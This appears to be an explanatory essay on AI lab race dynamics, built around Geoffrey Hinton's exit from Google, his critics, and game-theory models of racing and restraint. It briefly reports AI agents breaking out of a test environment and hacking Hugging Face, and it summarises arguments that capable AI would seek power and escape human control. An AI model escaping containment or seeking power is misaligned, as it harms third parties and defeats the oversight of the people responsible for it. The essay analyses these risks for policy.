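# Can individuals resist the race between AI labs? Researchers who leave to warn about risk

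## Why did Geoffrey Hinton leave Google, and what question does his leaving raise?

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Several other researchers have since resigned from leading AI companies, saying that competition is pushing the industry towards disaster. If they are right, can a researcher, a group of colleagues, a single company or a group of governments act against that competition, or does it leave them no real choice?

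Hinton had spent half a century on the technology he was warning about. He began work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, according to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023). He kept working on them through the 1970s and 1980s, when most of the industry had given up on them. According to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, he helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks, and led the development of AlexNet, a program that transformed image recognition. Google bought the small company he had founded with two of his students for $44 million, and he worked there part-time for ten years, rising to vice president and engineering fellow. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with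 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

### What he feared

Hinton came late to the worry that AI might take over, which made him famous outside his field. CNN reported that in a 2021 graduation address he called robots taking over "a very long way off" and said autonomous weapons frightened him much more. In March 2023 he told an American broadcaster that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or fewer. By May he was saying, in an interview for *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), that AI might become smarter than people in 20 years, or perhaps in five.

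Two things had influenced Hinton. He was shocked that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital intelligence has an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of one model can run at once and immediately share what each learns, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly. He gave Lazarus the example of a doctor who had seen 100 million patients.

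Hinton shared some fears that were widespread that spring, about convincing fake text and images and the loss of jobs. His larger fear was that people would lose control of AI. He argued that alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, might fail. People will let AI systems act in the world and set their own intermediate goals, because that makes the systems more efficient. Because more power helps with almost any goal, a capable system is likely to adopt the sub-goal of gaining power, whatever task it began with. Hinton added an evolutionary argument that if several such systems compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will prevail, and he saw no reason why being nice to humans would help it do so.

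That argument leads to extinction risk from AI, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Hinton has never claimed to have measured this risk. When Lazarus pressed him for a number, he offered 50 per cent, "in a very sloppy way", reasoning that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give them equal odds. He has since put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent in the coming decades, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In September 2026 he said that experts are guessing at the odds, according to Wood (2026) in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. The argument about sub-goals is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish a particular figure.

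### A departure over the race

Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving. At 75, he found technical work harder. He wanted to say good things about Google and thought people would believe them more readily if he no longer worked there. He had also noticed that he censored himself, as he thought anyone who works for an organisation must, even if it doesn't tell them what to say. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes a blunter version of this last reason, which he gave to another interviewer: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

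The second reason is an odd one for a man resigning in alarm, but Hinton had no misconduct to report. He wrote on Twitter that "Google has acted very responsibly", and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked him for a decade of contributions. Hinton objected to how the market around Google had changed. The company had built chatbots long before and had chosen not to release them, he told Lazarus, "but you can only do that when you're the leader." Once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, which had paid for the computing, he said Google had "no choice" but to release its own chatbot.

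OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI division), Anthropic, Meta and xAI are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Hinton was describing what is now called race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to move faster or take more risk because the others might. His account can be challenged, since Google had paid him for ten years and some of his former colleagues remember its conduct very differently. But if he was right about Google, a company that had behaved well for years gave up its restraint in response to a rival, even though no one there had changed their mind about the danger.

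Hinton told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work. In the interview's most quoted line, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In a thread on the forum LessWrong entitled *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, one commenter objected that Hinton was among the few people who could not say this. The objection has some force, because few others had kept working on neural networks when the field was out of favor. Hinton's excuse depends on his replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if he had not, and it is weaker for a pioneer than for the thousandth engineer.

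Hinton used the same reasoning about much larger actors. He argued that Google could not hold back because Microsoft would not, and that the West could not pause because "if they paused in the West, China wouldn't pause." He reported that Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then OpenAI's chief scientist, was also worried but did not think OpenAI could solve the problems by stopping its research. At each level, someone who might have held back points to someone else who would not. If this reasoning is right at every level, nobody's restraint makes any difference, and a warning from inside the industry can do little more than put the danger on record.

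### What he has argued since

Hinton has hardly changed his view on whether anyone can stop AI. He did not sign the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but he said companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Two days after his resignation became public, he told a conference that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it because companies and countries compete, MIT Sloan reported. Later in May 2023, he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it and continued building AI.

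His view of who might act on the risk has changed more. In 2023 he supported global regulation but doubted it would work, and thought scientists would probably devise better safeguards than regulators. In August 2025 he was still looking for a scientific answer. Fortune (2025) reported his proposal that developers should try to make superintelligent AI care for people as a mother cares for a baby, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. By the autumn of 2026 he was directing much of his effort at governments. On 16 September he addressed a briefing for US senators, a few days after Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown and Hinton had also called for a slowdown. That week, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), he also said that a "kill switch" for AI systems would not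 work in the long run. In an interview on 6 October he argued that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must for the US Food and Drug Administration, and that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare. In the same interview, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he insisted that AI will not stop, and that people should not refuse to use it, given its value in science, medicine and education.

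A week later he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. They were responding to an incident earlier in the year, when AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a testing environment and hacked the start-up Hugging Face. International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026) reports that Hinton likened the episode to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a precursor of something worse. He thinks it may take a serious incident to bring proper regulation.

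In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, published on 20 November 2026, Kennedy (2026) placed Hinton firmly among those who want AI slowed down quickly. Hinton told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that the industry was close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. A lab whose models speed up its own research could pull away from its rivals, which gives every lab a reason to get there first and leaves outsiders less time to check what it has built. Hinton was glad that Anthropic talks about the dangers, but he was not convinced by its case for pressing on in case China gets there first. In 2023 he had himself cited China as the reason no pause would happen. These positions are compatible, since someone can think a pause unlikely without accepting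 that labs ought to race, but his emphasis has shifted a long way.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and that the extinction figure had no basis in science. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang sells the chips that the AI labs depend on, and "all" is an exaggeration, but Hinton has been wrong before. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. A participant in the LessWrong thread judged in 2023 that he had been mostly right about the technology and completely wrong about the need for radiologists. That error is a reason for some caution about his view of the AI race, because forecasting a race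 also means forecasting how institutions will behave.

### The complaint from Google's earlier critics

The sharpest early criticism of Hinton came from people who shared his distrust of the race and had acted on it sooner. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and six colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Google was already using such models in its search engine. The paper argued that models trained on huge amounts of web text would absorb and amplify the prejudices in it. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives Gebru's account of what followed. The paper had passed the company's usual review, but managers then told her that all Google employees had to take their names off it. She set conditions, including a more transparent review process, and said she would consider resigning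 if Google did not meet them. She also sent an email to women colleagues accusing the company of silencing marginalised voices. The next day she learned she no longer had a job.

Google said that she had resigned, and Dean said that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders signed a protest petition within two weeks of her departure. In 2021 Dean apologised for how the company had handled her exit. That year Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, another AI researcher who had raised ethical concerns.

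Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had left Google in 2019 after organising employees against a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone images. She says Google forced her out, while Google says she chose to leave. She called Hinton's round of appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, an interview from the week of his announcement. She said he had not supported Gebru, Mitchell or her own campaign when they were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. She saw this as more than a personal failing, arguing that warnings work only if the people who give them are safe, so a senior figure who stays silent while a company punishes them tacitly endorses the punishment.

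According to Rolling Stone India, Hinton replied that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had stayed out of the matter because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. That explains his silence about one case, but it doesn't really answer Whittaker's point that a man of his standing could have made dissent safer for everyone below him.

Hinton had already made the quarrel worse by saying on television that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. Whittaker answered that present harms are existential for those who suffer them, and that she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness". A coalition letter published by Free Press also objected. Hinton later said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, but that being replaced as the most intelligent beings was the more serious threat. The two sides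 were partly arguing about different things. Hinton's argument about sub-goals does not depend on consciousness, so it would apply even to models that lack it. But the chance of a future catastrophe does not lessen the harms described in Gebru's paper, and her case is also evidence about Google, whose conduct Hinton was praising.

Whittaker disagreed further with Hinton about how to resist. Hinton had said that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving. She replied that he was right if the measure was personal ease, but she did not think it was more effective. She proposed instead that employees stay and collectively withhold their labour, since "without people doing it, it doesn't happen."

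### A law or a pressure

Gebru, too, denied that the race is beyond human control. In *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’* (2023), she told The Guardian that AI was a gold rush, "but it’s humans who decide whether all this should be done or not." Hinton's "no choice" contradicts this only if it means that race dynamics leave no room for choice, because whoever holds back is replaced or overtaken. In that case, a resignation changes who does the work and a company's restraint changes who leads, but the speed and the danger stay the same. On a weaker reading, the race puts pressure on people but still leaves them a choice. Those who hold back lose money, influence or position, sometimes a great deal of it, but they can still delay a product, change how a lab builds it, or move others to act.

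A single clear case in which one party's restraint lowered the risk, and no rival cancelled the gain, would refute the iron law. The weaker claim is compatible with such cases, and raises the questions of how much is lost through restraint, who loses it and how long the effect lasts. A clean test is hard to find, as Google's unreleased chatbots show. Google held them back for years, so restraint was possible. But OpenAI released its chatbot first, and a believer in the iron law can say that Google's caution only affected whose chatbot the public met first.

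In 2023 Hinton said Google had no choice, but in November 2026 he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Altman understand the risks and would "rather have the money". That accusation makes sense only if they could do otherwise. The executives tend to describe their own position as Hinton once described Google's. Several said in September 2026 that they wanted to slow down, but that competition, geopolitics and the US government's reluctance stood in the way, according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026).

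Resistance could occur at three levels, and the iron law may hold at one and fail at another. A person can refuse a task, speak out, leave, or move to other work, alone or with colleagues. Hinton has advised young researchers to compare the number of people improving AI with the far smaller number trying to keep it under control, and to ask where they could have the most impact. A company can hold off on training or releasing a model and hope that its rivals do not use the time to overtake it. Rival companies or governments can also make an agreement, so that none of them has to go first. The excuse that somebody else would have done the work applies only if somebody else is there to do it. Thousands of engineers could replace a researcher who leaves, and a handful of firms could take the place of a company that holds back. An agreement that included every serious competitor would leave nobody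 to do the work, but it would be hard to get them all to sign and to know whether they kept their word.

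## Why would competing labs take risks that none of them wants?

Labs that would all prefer a slow, careful race can still end up in a fast, dangerous one, because each controls only its own speed. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a way to work out when this happens. The easiest place to start is an invented example small enough to check by hand.

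### Two labs, careful or fast

Two equally capable labs are trying to build a powerful AI system. Each decides whether to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will do. The winner gains 100 points and the loser gains nothing. If both labs are careful, there is no risk of disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50 points on average. A fast lab always beats a careful one, but being fast creates a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, in which nobody gets the 100 points and everyone loses D points. If both labs are fast, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the chance of disaster is still 20 per cent.

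Let D be 50. Against a careful rival, a fast lab has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50, so it can expect 80 − 10 = 70. A careful lab could expect 50. Against a fast rival, a fast lab can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A careful lab cannot win against a fast rival and still suffers if that rival causes a disaster, so it can expect −10. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Both therefore race and can expect 30 each, when they could have expected 50 each by being careful.

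If D is 200 and everything else stays the same, a lone fast lab can expect 40, two fast labs get 0 each, and a careful lab facing a fast one gets −40. A lab is now better off being careful if its rival is careful, because 50 is more than 40, but it is still better off being fast if its rival is fast. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it can trust the other to do the same. It is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. The change happens at D = 150, where the value of racing alone, 80 − 0.2D, falls to 50.

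Labs in an assurance game may still race if they doubt each other's caution. Suppose D is 200 and a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. Being careful is worth 50p − 40(1 − p) and being fast is worth 40p, so the lab should be careful only if p is above 0.8. Two labs that each see a 70 per cent chance that the other will be careful will therefore race, even though both dread a disaster. The threshold falls to 50 per cent at D = 350 and to about 20 per cent at D = 1,000.

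So far the risk has been 20 per cent whether one lab races or both do. This puts Hinton's "somebody else would have" into numbers, because a lab that joins a rival already racing adds nothing to the danger. Suppose instead that the risk doubles to 40 per cent when both labs race. Against a racing rival, racing is then worth 30 − 0.4D and staying careful is worth −0.2D, so staying careful is better once D passes 150. The threshold against a careful rival is also 150. Above it, a lab should stay careful whatever its rival does, so it no longer needs to trust the rival.

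| This lab | Rival | D = 50 | D = 200 | D = 200, with 40% risk if both are fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| fast | careful | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| careful | fast | −10 | −40 | −40 |
| fast | fast | 30 | 0 | −50 |

When D is below 150, the doubled risk leaves the labs in a prisoner's dilemma, but one lab can now reduce the risk by holding back. If D is 50, a lab that drops out of a two-way race loses 20 points and halves the chance of disaster.

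In this example, a lab has to race only if it thinks a disaster would cost it less than 150 points, or if it thinks a disaster would be worse than that but distrusts its rival and believes its own haste would add nothing to the danger. Labs can be wrong about any of this. If a lab puts its own risk at 5 per cent, while accepting that a rival's would be 20, it expects 95 − 0.05D from racing alone, where D is the cost of a disaster, and will not prefer mutual restraint until D reaches 900.

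### Which game are they in?

Most public discussion treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, Axios applied the term to both labs and countries in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, because any lab or country that slows down alone risks losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find the same structure in the argument for a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of thinking. In that argument, racing alone is the best outcome (4 points in their table), followed by mutual restraint (3), mutual racing (2), and restraint while the opponent races (0).

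Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this ranking is wrong. They grant, for the sake of argument, that AGI may come soon and may let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. But they argue that a race also endangers the likely winner, who might lose control of a badly aligned system or provoke a preventive war by a country afraid of losing. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and point out that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

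*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the opposite view by defining each side's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If work on alignment slows the growth of capability, a side that pauses becomes less secure, so both sides cut that work to the minimum. The conclusion follows from this definition, which has no term for a disaster that hurts both sides. Leaving that out is like setting D at zero in the example, which always makes racing the better choice. The paper justifies its focus on the rival by saying that defeat by an opponent is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a prospective one. This may well describe how governments think, but it is a weaker guide to what would be good for them, especially if the danger is only a few years away.

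*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's LessWrong post from August 2026, compares racing with mutual restraint, in which nobody builds the system and the payoff is 0. If victory is worth W and a disaster, which has probability p, is worth −D, then racing against a rival who has stopped is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative when p is greater than W/(W + D), so above that threshold neither side gains by breaking mutual restraint. Someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good should therefore prefer restraint at any risk above 10 per cent. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both given figures of 10 per cent or more. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but that does affect how much trust a side needs before it will stop.

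Labs give up more through restraint in the post than in the two-lab example, where careful labs still build the system and one of them still wins. With a 20 per cent risk and a prize of 100, labs that only had to be careful would prefer mutual restraint once D reached 150. If they had to give up the prize altogether, D would have to reach 400. It should therefore be easier to agree on a slower race than on no race.

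One reader of the post objected that victory may be worth far more to the people in charge than the post assumes. An executive who expects to die of old age might see fast progress in AI as a chance to live almost indefinitely. The objection is a good one, because the game depends on how the people making the decision value its outcomes, and they may value them very differently from everyone else who bears the risk. Even in the example with D at 50, a lab that goes fast against a careful rival gains 20 points, while the rival loses 60. Of those 60 points, 50 are the lost chance of the prize and 10 are the rival's exposure to disaster. The calculation leaves out the harm to the public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into a firm's impatience for profit, the danger it creates for others and the contest for the prize.

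### How much safety a team gives up

Real labs can adjust their caution by degrees. They decide how many tests to run and how long to delay a release, and each can cut its precautions slightly in response to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this process, and most later work draws on that model.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.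 Cutting corners gains a team little when μ is large, because skill decides the race, but a reckless team can beat a much better one when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than having an equally careful rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety once μ is as large as en. More teams (n), more enmity (e) and a smaller role for skill (μ) all reduce safety.

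Lowering enmity in this model is equivalent to raising D, so making the teams less hostile to one another has the same effect as making them more afraid of a disaster. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, an enmity of 1 corresponds to D = 0, an enmity of 0.5 to D = 100 and an enmity of 0.4 to D = 150.

Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, only weaker teams take risks, to make up for their lower capability. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut precautions enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. It sets s at its lead divided by e, so the narrower its lead, the fewer precautions it takes. With μ at 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

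| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that cannot tell where it stands does not know whether cutting corners is worth the risk. Knowing every team's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when both enmity and the importance of skill are low. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. A larger field then makes it less likely that a weak, risk-taking team will win. When the importance of skill (μ) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster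 is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The teams choose once and cannot respond to each other's choices. Only the winner's precautions matter, so a careless team that comes second does no harm. All the teams feel the same enmity and know the rules, including the odds of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues offer the model as a source of insight, and its percentages are not forecasts.

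*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model to support the finding about the number of competitors. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same is true in the two-lab example when D is above 200 and the risk stays at 20 per cent. Both labs expect a loss from racing, but either would lose more by slowing down alone.

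Yet in the same model, a single firm has some power. If it can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors also slow down, because they have less to fear from it. The iron law instead predicts that rivals will use the time to overtake. The model's result assumes that rivals believe the commitment and that they have something to gain from spending more on safety once the pressure eases.

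The pressure to race also depends on how far apart the competitors are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they fear each other more than the catastrophe. Between these extremes, they play an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are almost level. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races on in the hope of overtaking it, which cannot happen between equal states. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

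Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The mathematics does not depend on their affiliation, but the paper also argues that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see the danger. Its evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to how much risk a government would accept to stay ahead of a rival.

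### When rivals can respond

Companies compete repeatedly, so a lab that cuts corners this year faces its rivals' response next year. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* what would make cooperation likely in these conditions. They define cooperation as each company maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on everything else.

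They give a simple test. Call the payoff from mutual cooperation a, from cooperating alone b, from defecting alone c and from mutual defection d. A company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p should cooperate itself if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. This yields five conditions that favour cooperation:

- *High trust*: each company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
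- *Shared upside*: mutual cooperation is worth more.
- *Low exposure*: a company loses less if it cooperates and its rival does not.
- *Low advantage*: a company gains less by exploiting a rival that cooperates.
- *Shared downside*: mutual defection is worse for both.

The conditions can conflict. Raising D from 50 to 200 in the two-lab example makes cheating less profitable and a mutual race less attractive, but it also lowers the payoff for being the only careful lab from −10 to −40. Greater fear of disaster therefore helps only if the labs also have some reason to trust each other.

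Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal by being first, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. These forces are weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, regulators lack the information to set good rules, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. On this account, competition leads to a dangerous race when the harm from accidents falls on others. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarised the researchers' proposed remedies as communicating risks and benefits, collaborating on technical work, greater transparency and incentives to follow standards.

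Repeated interaction helps because a company can reward a careful rival and retaliate against a reckless one, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-off examples make the outlook seem worse than it is. But they admit that their division between cooperating and defecting is too neat, because a company may neglect safety without meaning to and its rivals may misread its actions.

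*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams tend to adopt the strategies of those doing well. Pairs of teams compete over many rounds for a large final prize, with smaller gains along the way. An unsafe team moves s times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but with probability r it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Some teams are always safe, others are always unsafe, and a third kind starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

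If the prize is near, the outcome depends on two thresholds of risk. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their gains with probability r, so both would do better to be safe if r is greater than 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Teams face a dilemma between these thresholds, because they would all gain from safety but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. As the number of teams grows beyond two, the dilemma extends to higher levels of risk, until safety doesn't spread by itself at any level. This happens because a larger field is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins. If the prize is distant, the gains along the way matter more, and the safe and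 copying strategies take over.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only within the dilemma and can do harm outside it. This conclusion does not carry over to extinction risk, because a team in their model can lose no more than its winnings in a setback, and they measure welfare by the teams' average payoff. A 30 per cent chance of ruin can therefore count as worthwhile innovation. A version in which the teams share the setback still leaves out everyone who is not racing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends this work to networks of firms with unequal influence and finds that the network's structure affects the outcome of the race.

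### Pacing without a government

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse whether two firms that care only about profit could hold themselves back. Each firm can see what the other is doing and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The firms can race, pause, or pace their work by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

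In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm races while the other's path stays the same, the racing firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two gains with the effective hazard, a single figure for the danger of racing. If the hazard is below the smaller gain, both firms prefer to race, and lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above the larger gain, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader would benefit from slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. If it is between the two gains, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both stable.

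One of their numerical examples lies in this middle range. If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it also keeps racing. This loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race. If the rival would respond by slowing down too, the leader's slowdown leads to lasting safety and is more profitable than racing.

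In the one-off example with D at 50, both labs preferred mutual restraint but could not keep to it. That prisoner's dilemma disappears in this model when two firms start level and at the safety threshold, because they can keep to restraint whenever both prefer it. Each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. This strategy works because a firm that cheats gains very little if its rival notices at once.

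A firm that cheats gains much more if its rival notices late. When new capabilities stay hidden for a time L, the cheating firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company, could shorten the delay. If safety is already far behind at the start, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue in the meantime. Faster progress on safety and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

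This need not conflict with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, so they know only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing in time to respond. Publishing a ranking of the labs could therefore make them less careful, while letting outsiders check how fast each lab is moving could make them more careful.

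*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people seemed to respond to their rivals' conduct. Pairs of participants chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

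In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were a little under twice as high after their rival had made one, across 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that of being ahead or behind, which was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed. Players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would act if a mistake might hurt everyone. Still, the copying it found makes restraint possible between two careful rivals, while also letting one reckless move start a race.

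### How well the models fit real labs

Some of the conditions for restraint hold among the frontier labs. They are few enough to watch each other closely, although the threat of new competitors remains. They also compete repeatedly, so a lab that releases a badly tested model can expect its rivals to respond within months and to remember what it did. Recursive self-improvement could change that. If a lab believes that its next model will put it permanently ahead, it has little reason to fear later retaliation. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-off game. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors.

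Labs can see only part of what their rivals do. Anyone can test a released model, but the precautions behind it and the company's more capable unreleased models are much harder to observe. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to tell the public that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software. Labs decide for themselves how long to withhold such information, and this delay is what makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

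The models may be least realistic about who causes the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and the main version of the LessWrong post, the danger depends entirely on the leading lab. That assumption fits a disaster in which the first superintelligent system takes over, but not an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, because a lab doesn't have to win the race for its agents to hack another company. If any lab's systems could cause a disaster, each additional racer adds to the risk, and the two-lab example with the 40 per cent risk is the better guide. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes a similar point in a reply to a reader, which says that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe, mutual restraint is the only stable outcome when the risk is high enough.

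None of these models includes the people who move between the labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and many researchers have friends and former colleagues at rival companies. These ties spread technical knowledge, which may make the race closer, but they also give each lab a better idea of how seriously the others take the danger. The July petition did the same on a larger scale. Its signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so each company could see that people inside the others also wanted to slow down. However, those employees do not decide how fast their companies move, so an executive deciding whether to trust a rival still has to judge the rival's executives.

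## Have scientists held back a technology that others were racing to build?

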